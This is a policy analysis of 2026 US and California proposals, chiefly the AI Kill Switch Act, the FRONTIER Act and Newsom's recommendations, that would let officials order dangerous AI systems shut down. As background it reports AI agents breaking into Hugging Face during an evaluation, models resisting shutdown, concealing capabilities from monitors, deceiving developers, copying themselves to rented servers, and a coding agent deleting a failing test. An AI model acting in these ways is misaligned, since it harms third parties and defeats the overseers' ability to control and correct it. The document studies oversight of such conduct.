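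Portman and Peters's bill won committee approval by voice vote in August 2022, but the Senate did not pass it as a separate bill. In October senators filed a version of it as an amendment to the defence bill, according to the Congressional Record (2022). That version became law in December, ten days after the committee printed its report on the separate bill. Rounds's proposal made even less progress on its own, with none recorded between July 2025 and its appearance in the defence bill that December. Neither proposal had any prospect of its own vote, but both passed quickly once they were part of a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway. The Institute for Law & AI also sees a key role for the defence authorisation in AI policy, but its reason is that the government is giving AI a higher priority in military operations.

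The subject does not have to be strictly military, since the 2022 act was mostly about civil emergencies. The fiscal 2026 act also requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. That guidance is relevant to the stolen-model scenario that worried Wasil and colleagues.

A measure's content probably matters as much as the bill that carries it, though. The two successful measures put duties only on government officials. The Congressional Budget Office found that Portman and Peters's bill would require nothing of private companies and would not affect direct spending. Romney's bill would have required a government review before AI companies could reach their customers, which would have drawn opposition whatever bill carried it. Harrigan's amendment would be a fairer test of the defence route, since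 it is ambitious but imposes its duties almost entirely on the Pentagon. Its failure would show that a measure can cost industry little, be filed to the defence bill, and still not pass.

A sponsor who passes a planning requirement as part of a defense bill may have to accept changes, as Rounds did when the final text left out his financing ideas. This route also favours giving the planning to the Defense Department, because the bill mostly covers its programmes. The Pentagon has money, secure buildings and practice in writing contingency plans. But an emergency at a private developer would first concern civilian agencies, which would have little reason to follow a plan that the Pentagon had written for itself.

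### What a required report changes

In the earlier example of a model that copies itself to rented servers, the duty officer would have RAND's estimates of catastrophic risk over 30 years under the two enacted laws and, if Homeland Security has written the annex, advice on feeding people when the power grid is down. She would not have instructions on whom to contact. Harrigan's preparedness plans might include them, since the plans would have to describe how the Pentagon would coordinate with the developer and the company that owns the servers.

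A report can still change how officials behave in the months before it is due, because the department must assign the subject to somebody and members of Congress have a date on which to ask questions. Without that pressure, a department's own plans can fall behind. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for the responsible use of AI, with 64 efforts. In April 2026, 29 of them were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), reporting on a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts. A working council meant to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

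The same office, under the chief digital and AI officer, would run Harrigan's initiative. Its officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The office would therefore receive a new mandate before finishing its previous one, and Harrigan's minimum qualifications for new staff could slow recruitment further. His yearly count of filled posts would at least show the shortage without another audit.

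The law can fix only some of these weaknesses. The auditors warned that the council could lapse again because it had no charter saying who did what and how often it should meet. Section 1535 names the steering committee's chairs and sets a minimum number of meetings, so the committee is less likely to lapse unnoticed. But a statute cannot make four-star officers take the meetings seriously. Details such as deadlines also matter. Under the 2022 act, the assessment had a deadline and appeared late, while the annex had no deadline and may not exist.

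GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a Senate committee requested the audit in a report on an earlier defence bill. Without that request, the public would probably not know about the empty posts. GAO also recommended that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests its auditors doubt the department will act on advice alone.

A required report would be most useful for emergency planning if it listed the legal powers that officials lack. The 2022 act asks Homeland Security to recommend additional authorities for carrying out its strategy, and Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon look for gaps in its own authorities. Either list could give the drafters of an emergency-power bill a firmer basis than a senator's warning that the government may not be able to respond. To help them, the list would have to arrive before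 the emergency and name the specific orders that no official can currently give.

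## The 2026 bills that would let Washington order an AI system shut down

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market without a law written for that purpose. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

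Members of Congress from both parties asked what legal basis the Commerce Department had for the export controls, and a legal technology firm sued (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The department withdrew the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The episode showed that an export rule can switch off a commercial model, though clumsily, but such a rule would do little about a rogue agent that an American company runs for American customers.

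Several bills would give officials specific authority to order an AI system shut down. The two most developed are in the House, and they differ on which official could act and when.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would require companies to maintain a way to stop their own AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Officials would not get direct access to a developer's servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

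The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. CISA would update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Read literally, the revenue test exempts a model in the year of its release, since a model launched in June 2027, for example, would have earned nothing in 2026.

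Each covered company would have to be able to stop its system from processing requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Suppose a hospital group schedules surgery with an agent built on a covered model, and other customers' agents start tampering with their own logs. A complete shutdown would stop the tampering but leave the hospitals without a schedule, unless the developer had prepared a way to move them to last year's model first.

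The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom would have a veto. The action would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Four kinds of event would be a "covered incident":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
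- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Three of these incidents can happen before anyone is hurt, when an order could still prevent harm. But the Secretary must first determine that the incident "has occurred". An official who learned that a planned update would probably make a model resist shutdown could not use the power until the model had resisted.

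A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of what the system did), notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The duty to preserve evidence would begin only with the order, so routine deletion could destroy important logs before then.

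Under the bill, the company would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it. A company that noticed the four-and-a-half-day intrusion at Hugging Face when it began and took all 15 days would have told the government more than ten days after the intrusion ended. Officials might hear sooner from the victim, and CISA could subpoena documents, but the bill gives them no right to a fast report from the one company sure to have the records.

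The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, both after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The higher fine would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might pay the fine and keep running while it fought the order. A lawsuit would be more effective against such a company, and the Attorney General could ask a federal court for relief even when a violation is only about to occur.

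### Why the July breach may fall outside the bill

The bill's drafters had probably settled its main provisions before they knew about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* presented the bill as an answer to it. The text on Lieu's website carries a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight before OpenAI's role became public. The breach did draw attention to the bill.

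An incident counts under the bill only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately tempt models to hide things and resist shutdown, and companies would have a reason to test less if they had to report every time a test succeeded in this.

OpenAI said that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation" of its models' hacking abilities, so its lawyers could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left once they entered another company's systems. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", so a court could decide either way. A second obstacle, according to Broadband Breakfast, is that the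 bill covers systems offered to third parties, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The same question about testing arises for the three intrusions that Anthropic found when it reviewed its own evaluation runs.

Congress could fix most of this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. It would still need to deal with companies that rent out computers. In the earlier example of a model that copies itself to rented servers, the head of the agency could not have given the server company an order under the Kill Switch Act, because a company that only rents out machines is not a covered entity.

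### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on the same day that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Obernolte and Trahan's bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also have established CAISI in law, according to a summary from Trahan's office. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

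The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold Senator Romney used in 2024. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing and stay under Lieu's $100 million threshold, while Obernolte's threshold would stay the same.

Larger developers would have more duties, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the independent organisations that assess companies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated,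 what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

Under this trigger, an official could act before an incident occurs. The power also covers development, so it would apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, as in the 2024 loss-of-control scenario, where managers overruled the safety team and nobody outside the company knew. A licensed auditor with access to the company's records could have raised the alarm.

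The drawback is that "imminent catastrophic risk" is a forecast. Engineers can usually establish whether a model interfered with a shutdown command, but the company's scientists and the government's may honestly disagree about whether a catastrophe is imminent, and the company would know more about the model. Lieu's triggers would be easier to defend in court, but Obernolte's would be more useful to an official who correctly predicted a catastrophe.

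The bills would also give the power to different agencies, Lieu's to Homeland Security and Obernolte's to Commerce. If Congress passed both as introduced, the two secretaries could give the same company conflicting instructions. Lieu's bill would require Homeland Security to consult Commerce, which would make this less likely, but only when Homeland Security acted first.

On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised bill. According to Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, her version would require more reporting of safety incidents. It would also apply disclosure and audit rules to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build new models with little human help. Wasil and colleagues thought the best time to intervene was before that process accelerated. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. By the end of November she had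 not released the full text.

### The Senate's bills and its stalled negotiations

The Senate's simplest proposal was the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would have required developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down. The Senate blocked it in September (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

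Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim proposed to act earlier, by testing frontier models before public release. The July text of Warner's bill, from the U.S. Senate (2026), provides for these tests and creates an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It defines a frontier model by its ability, or potential ability after modification, to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover a cheap but dangerous model that both House bills miss. However, someone has to test a model to know whether it qualifies, while a company can quickly calculate its computing costs. The September version of the bill may differ, and neither version had become law by early December.

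Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They also aimed to let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

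Federal courts would have had a role in blocking a release, and companies could have challenged the decision there. The negotiators had not settled how much the government could do on its own. If officials had to persuade a judge first, a company would get a hearing before its release was blocked, and the delay would be safe as long as the model stayed unreleased. The same procedure would be dangerous for a system already running, because a judge might need several days to understand the evidence, about as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran put the order first and the court afterwards, which works better for shutting down a running system.

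Cruz described the aim as dealing with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", so the agreement might not have covered rogue agents. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

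| Proposal | Who could act | When | What they could do | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | After a covered incident | Order proportionate action, up to shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Suspend or restrict a company's AI development | Trahan rewriting it |
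| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers only | No government trigger | Shut down their own systems | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | US government, with a role for federal courts | When officials judge a model unsafe | Block its release | No agreement when last reported, in September |

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have NIST write standards for identifying AI agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access. An emergency order under any of these proposals would be much easier to carry out if somebody knew which agents were running and whose they were.

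### Vague triggers

The Kill Switch Act sets no minimum severity for a loss-of-control scenario. If a programmer tells a coding agent to make software pass its tests and the agent deletes the test that keeps failing, it has pursued a goal its operator did not intend, so this would arguably be a covered incident. The company would have to report it within 15 days or risk a fine. The Secretary could also issue an order, although only a very mild one would be proportionate.

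A large developer could see a great many such cases, and CISA might miss a serious report among them. The bill excuses trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but that does not narrow the definition. CISA could not easily narrow it either, because its annual rules would cover which companies and systems count, not which incidents do. The trigger for concealing an "intention" is also a problem, because officials would have to decide what an AI system intends.

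Even when a bill defines its trigger clearly, officials need time to establish that it has been met. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Giella reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said officials had investigated and ruled out a cyberattack or a coordinated operation by another country. An official with the power Lieu proposed would also have had to determine whether an AI system was responsible before ordering any company to act.

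Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, objects to the whole approach. He told NBC that AI has not reached the point where systems "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The summer's incidents partly support him, since Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest intrusion, and a company won't shut down a system if it doesn't know there is a problem. But if current systems are easy to stop, keeping that ability would be a small burden on developers, and Congress could require it along with monitoring, before it becomes difficult.

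The sponsors mostly argue that the power is needed and say less about its limits. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compared such controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The sponsors' best answer to the charge of vagueness is the proportionality requirement, which limits what an official can do about a trivial incident. A better definition would also require that the behaviour could plausibly lead to deaths or damage on the scale the bill already specifies.

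### Appeals and the length of an order

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be considered denied. The company could also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill would give customers no right to appeal, even if an order shut down a service their business depended on.

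It is hard to avoid having a shutdown order take effect immediately. If an appeal suspended the order, a company could keep a dangerous system running for up to a week just by filing one. The more serious flaw in the Kill Switch Act is that an order has no expiry date. It affects one company but could last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down, and the bill does not describe what the company would have to show to restart. Even the Center for AI Policy's far more sweeping 2024 draft put time limits on its emergency powers. An order that lapsed after two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it, with reasons, would still leave time to contain the system.

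The June export controls drew complaints about their legal basis and affected users they did not target. The Kill Switch Act would at least give a company a written standard to argue about and Congress a report, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

### Models that a developer can no longer stop

A developer cannot switch off the copies other people have made of an openly published model. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to be able to stop its own service, so the Act could end only the version of such a model that the developer hosts. When CISA updates the definitions, it would have to consider how developers make their weights available. That could lead it to exempt open models because they cannot comply, or to treat them more strictly for the same reason, and the bill does not specify which.

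Lieu's reply is that closed models pose the more immediate risk. In August he argued for passing the bill within the year because "the advanced closed-weight models are already doing" unauthorised hacks, according to a transcript excerpt from Ted Lieu's office (2026). He is right that the developers involved in the summer's breaches still controlled their models, and a law that covers those cases is worth having. But his argument gets weaker as open models improve, and it does not address stolen weights. In a November report proposing state shutdown orders, California officials likewise acknowledged that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

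### Pre-emption of state law

The most organised opposition to the FRONTIER Act concerns pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

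The clause does not mention shutdown orders, so a state might still be able to issue one. But the state could lose the reports it would need to know when to do so. The Kill Switch Act has no general pre-emption clause, and would override state law only to keep the information that companies submit out of public-records requests.

In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the earlier draft, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. They predicted that technology companies would use the provision to get state measures struck down in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill died after the White House opposed it. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, he agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic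 risks that cross state lines, but said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

Obernolte says the bill would give developers clear rules. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, warned at the same debate that states might each define AI products differently. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

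The case for a single federal power to order emergency shutdowns is strong, because one model serves customers in every state and conflicting orders would waste time. The case for removing state reporting rules is weaker, since a second report takes a company an hour and gives another government a chance to notice a problem. Trahan's revision would create a federal "floor", leaving more protective state laws in place and displacing weaker ones. Lieu has also said he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling.

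### After the midterms

On 9 November, Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass his bill in the lame-duck session. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. The bill had not left committee by late November, and this Congress was due to end on 3 January. The year-end defence bill, which carried the two earlier planning laws, was by then attracting proposals to restrict chip exports, so a shutdown power would have had to compete for space. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

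On 14 September President Trump said the government already had adequate powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. That threat is most serious for the FRONTIER Act, which would lose its Republican author if Trahan went ahead alone.

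Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate, and 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member votes. Kennedy, Moran and Lawler have shown that some Republicans want rules for stopping rogue AI, but Republicans would find it harder to vote against the President on an override than to vote for a bill.

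The administration was also preparing a proposal that could affect all these bills. An executive order of 29 September gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" and consider whether that definition should replace the existing one for artificial intelligence, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order does not say whether the draft will become public. Lieu's bill uses the existing definition, so if Congress adopted a narrower one, some systems could fall outside the Secretary's emergency power even if the section creating that power stayed the same.

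## California's Office of Emergency Services as AI emergency manager

While Congress debated who should be able to stop an AI system, California already had a law directing reports of AI incidents to its disaster agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods, so it has staff on duty at night and contacts in every county. Its AI work has mostly been receiving reports. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that the state should also be able to shut down a dangerous model.

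### What companies must report

In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch and accept outside safety audits, and would have made their liability for harm clearer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Senate Bill 53, which he signed in September 2025, was the compromise. California Assembly staff called it "light-touch" because companies must explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but the state sets no standard for how well they do it.

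California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could give the state its earliest warning of a danger growing inside a company, as in the 2024 loss-of-control scenario. But the company writes them, so managers who had overruled their safety team would also decide what to tell the state.

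The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

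A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Three of the four definitions require harm to have happened. A foreign state could steal a model's weights, and the developer would not have to report the theft until it had hurt somebody. If a model copied itself to rented servers, as in the earlier example, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to escape and the escape had made a catastrophe materially more likely. Newsom's officials evidently doubted that the definition covered the summer's breaches, because the governor later asked how to extend it to them.

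The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell "an authority" suited to the incident, such as the police, but that authority need not be Cal OES. A company could call the county sheriff on the first day and file its report with Cal OES two weeks later, and the act does not require the sheriff to tell Cal OES in the meantime.

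### What Cal OES can do with a report

California Assembly staff described the reporting system as a way to have severe events "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". Cal OES can track these events. It must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. It may also forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, which may make companies more candid but prevents outsiders from checking what officials did with them.

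The act does not let Cal OES inspect a company, demand logs or order anyone to stop a model. An incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but the developer doesn't have to state whether the incident is still going on. Only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to report, and only if the company is above the revenue threshold. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

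Two other provisions could leave Cal OES with less information than it needs. The act protects safety employees who take their concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it does not list Cal OES as a protected recipient. Cal OES may also let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, even one that sends nothing to California. This would save developers from writing two reports, but California could lose the same information it might lose under a federal pre-emption law.

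Cal OES has published little about this work. Its cybersecurity centre's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, has a portal for incident reports and risk summaries. The page also offers public bodies in California free membership of a national network that shares warnings about cyberattacks. A county water district could learn about a rogue AI agent through that network, although the page doesn't connect the network with the portal. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. A low number of incidents would be hard to interpret because the definition of an incident excludes so much.

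On 29 September 2024 the Governor of California (2024) announced that he had signed an earlier law on Cal OES's role in AI, Senate Bill 896. It requires the office to expand its work on AI and to analyse the threats that generative AI could pose to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties. This work is closer to ordinary emergency planning, because officials can look for weaknesses in a power grid without waiting for a developer to report anything.

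New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It gives oversight to the Department of Financial Services, which is used to supervising companies, while California chose an agency used to handling disasters. The largest developers operate in both states, and once they have reported an incident to New York, they have little reason to delay telling California. New York's deadline may therefore give California earlier warning without any change to California's law.

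### The November 2026 recommendations

After the summer's breaches, Newsom returned to some of the ideas he had vetoed. On 18 September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him, in consultation with Cal OES, on four changes to the law: placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories, having verifiers check the safety documents that companies file, requiring a kill switch for frontier models, and adding loss-of-control incidents to the incidents that companies must report.

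The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went further. Newsom released it on 18 November, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes it. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield, who had taken part in the Venice meeting that called for national AI authorities.

| | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | November 2026 recommendations |
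|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline |
| Outside checks | Large developers disclose how far they use them | Licensed verifiers test models throughout training and use |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Shutdown | No requirement and no state power | Developers must show that they can do it, and the state can order it |
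| AI that builds AI | Risk assessments may cover it | Developers disclose the computing they use for it, and the state can cap it |

The developer would act first. Al Bayan reports that companies would have to prepare containment protocols with their cloud providers, covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Involving cloud providers would help contain a model running on rented machines, a case that the federal Kill Switch Act largely does not cover.

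Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control would trigger a state order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, adds that the developer must also be unable or unwilling to contain the danger. This would keep the state out of incidents that a company is already handling. But officials would have to judge when a company had failed, and engineers who are making slow progress will usually ask for more time. A time limit in each containment protocol would settle the question beforehand.

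An order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, so they might disable a model's agents and leave its ordinary chat service running. The order would have no fixed length, and officials would lift it once the imminent danger had passed.

Published accounts are less clear about who would sign the order, referring to state officials without naming one. After every order, Cal OES would investigate, draw lessons and update the state's safety guidance, much like the incident review CNAS wanted in Washington. If Cal OES also issued the orders, it would be investigating its own decisions. The governor could sign them instead, but might find it harder than an emergency manager would to admit that an order had been unnecessary.

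Much of the evidence for an order would come from the verifiers, who would have to give regulators their full findings. Their independence is already in doubt. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report therefore recommends that the state license verifiers and consider assigning them to companies itself. The executive order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 2027 just to publish the criteria and application process for verifiers, so if a shutdown power passed this winter, it would at first rely on evidence from other sources, including the developer.

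Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report and mentioned independent evaluation in particular. CalMatters did not quote him on the shutdown power.

The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December, so if the 30 days run from his announcement, they would have about two weeks to examine a power that no US state has had. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", and if he wants the same law, there is little reason to rush the bill.

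Until a bill passes, the state's main recourse is a lawsuit. In the week of the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A court could eventually make the company pay, and that prospect may make developers more careful, but a lawsuit filed months after the breach cannot stop it.

### The argument about emergency powers

The libertarian Cato Institute argued in October 2026 that governors may already have too much power in an AI emergency. State legislatures wrote many emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and often defined a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many of these laws let a governor who declares an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Governors could use the same powers against AI companies, with possibly irreversible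 consequences.

California's law fits this description well. Its Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause of a state of emergency and allows the governor to commandeer private property, which could presumably include a data centre. The state of emergency that Newsom declared over COVID-19 in March 2020 lasted almost three years.

Cato's examples also come from the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 so that a declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky, Ohio and other states also passed limits. These changes all came after governors had used the powers, when opinion about the limits had become partisan.

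Cato proposes four limits for AI:

1. A governor could act only on objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved.
2. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days.
3. Declarations would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
4. The law would specify which emergency powers apply to AI and exclude the most sweeping ones.

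California's proposed shutdown power satisfies the fourth limit fairly well, since it applies to particular models and requires the mildest measure that works. It does not satisfy the third, because an order could last as long as officials thought the danger did, but an expiry date would be easy to add. The second limit suits a statewide emergency better than an order against one company, since legislators are poorly placed to vote on whether a particular model is safe to restart. A judge who could hear both sides' experts would be a better check on that kind of order.

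The first limit is the most difficult. Cato argues that a laboratory's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny, but that warning may be the only evidence in the first hours of an emergency. Cato answers the general objection about speed by saying that its reforms would not stop a governor from acting in those hours. That is clearly true of the deadlines for approval and expiry, but a governor who must first obtain an independent finding would have to wait for it. The legislature could let officials act on a company's warning for two or three days while independent experts examined the logs. It would need to protect companies that raised the alarm in good faith, or they would have a reason to keep quiet.

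### Why have the powers ready

Cato argues that states should set the rules before anyone is tempted to abuse them. This is also one of the best arguments for legislating early, and the pandemic reforms show how much harder it is to set the rules afterwards. In June 2025, more than a year before the breach of Hugging Face, Newsom's first expert group similarly warned that the opportunity to set up effective AI governance "may not remain open indefinitely", as TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reported.

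Officials who lack a suitable power will probably use an unsuitable one, as the Commerce Department did in June when it put export controls on Anthropic's models. A governor with only a general emergency statute would face a similar choice between doing nothing and doing too much. A shutdown law would also make companies work out in advance, with cloud providers, how to stop a model, and rehearse doing it. An emergency declaration could not make them do that overnight.

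The drawback of a shutdown law is that officials may use the power because they have it. Cato cites a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 percent thought it significantly or moderately likely. A governor facing a public that frightened could order a shutdown on weak evidence and be praised for it. But without the law, the public would be just as frightened and the governor would still have older, broader powers. A narrow law protects companies and citizens only if it replaces those powers in an AI emergency. California's bill would therefore need a clause that stops the governor from using the Emergency Services Act to seize a data centre, and published accounts of the recommendations mention no such clause.

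## China's national emergency plan and its AI response guidelines

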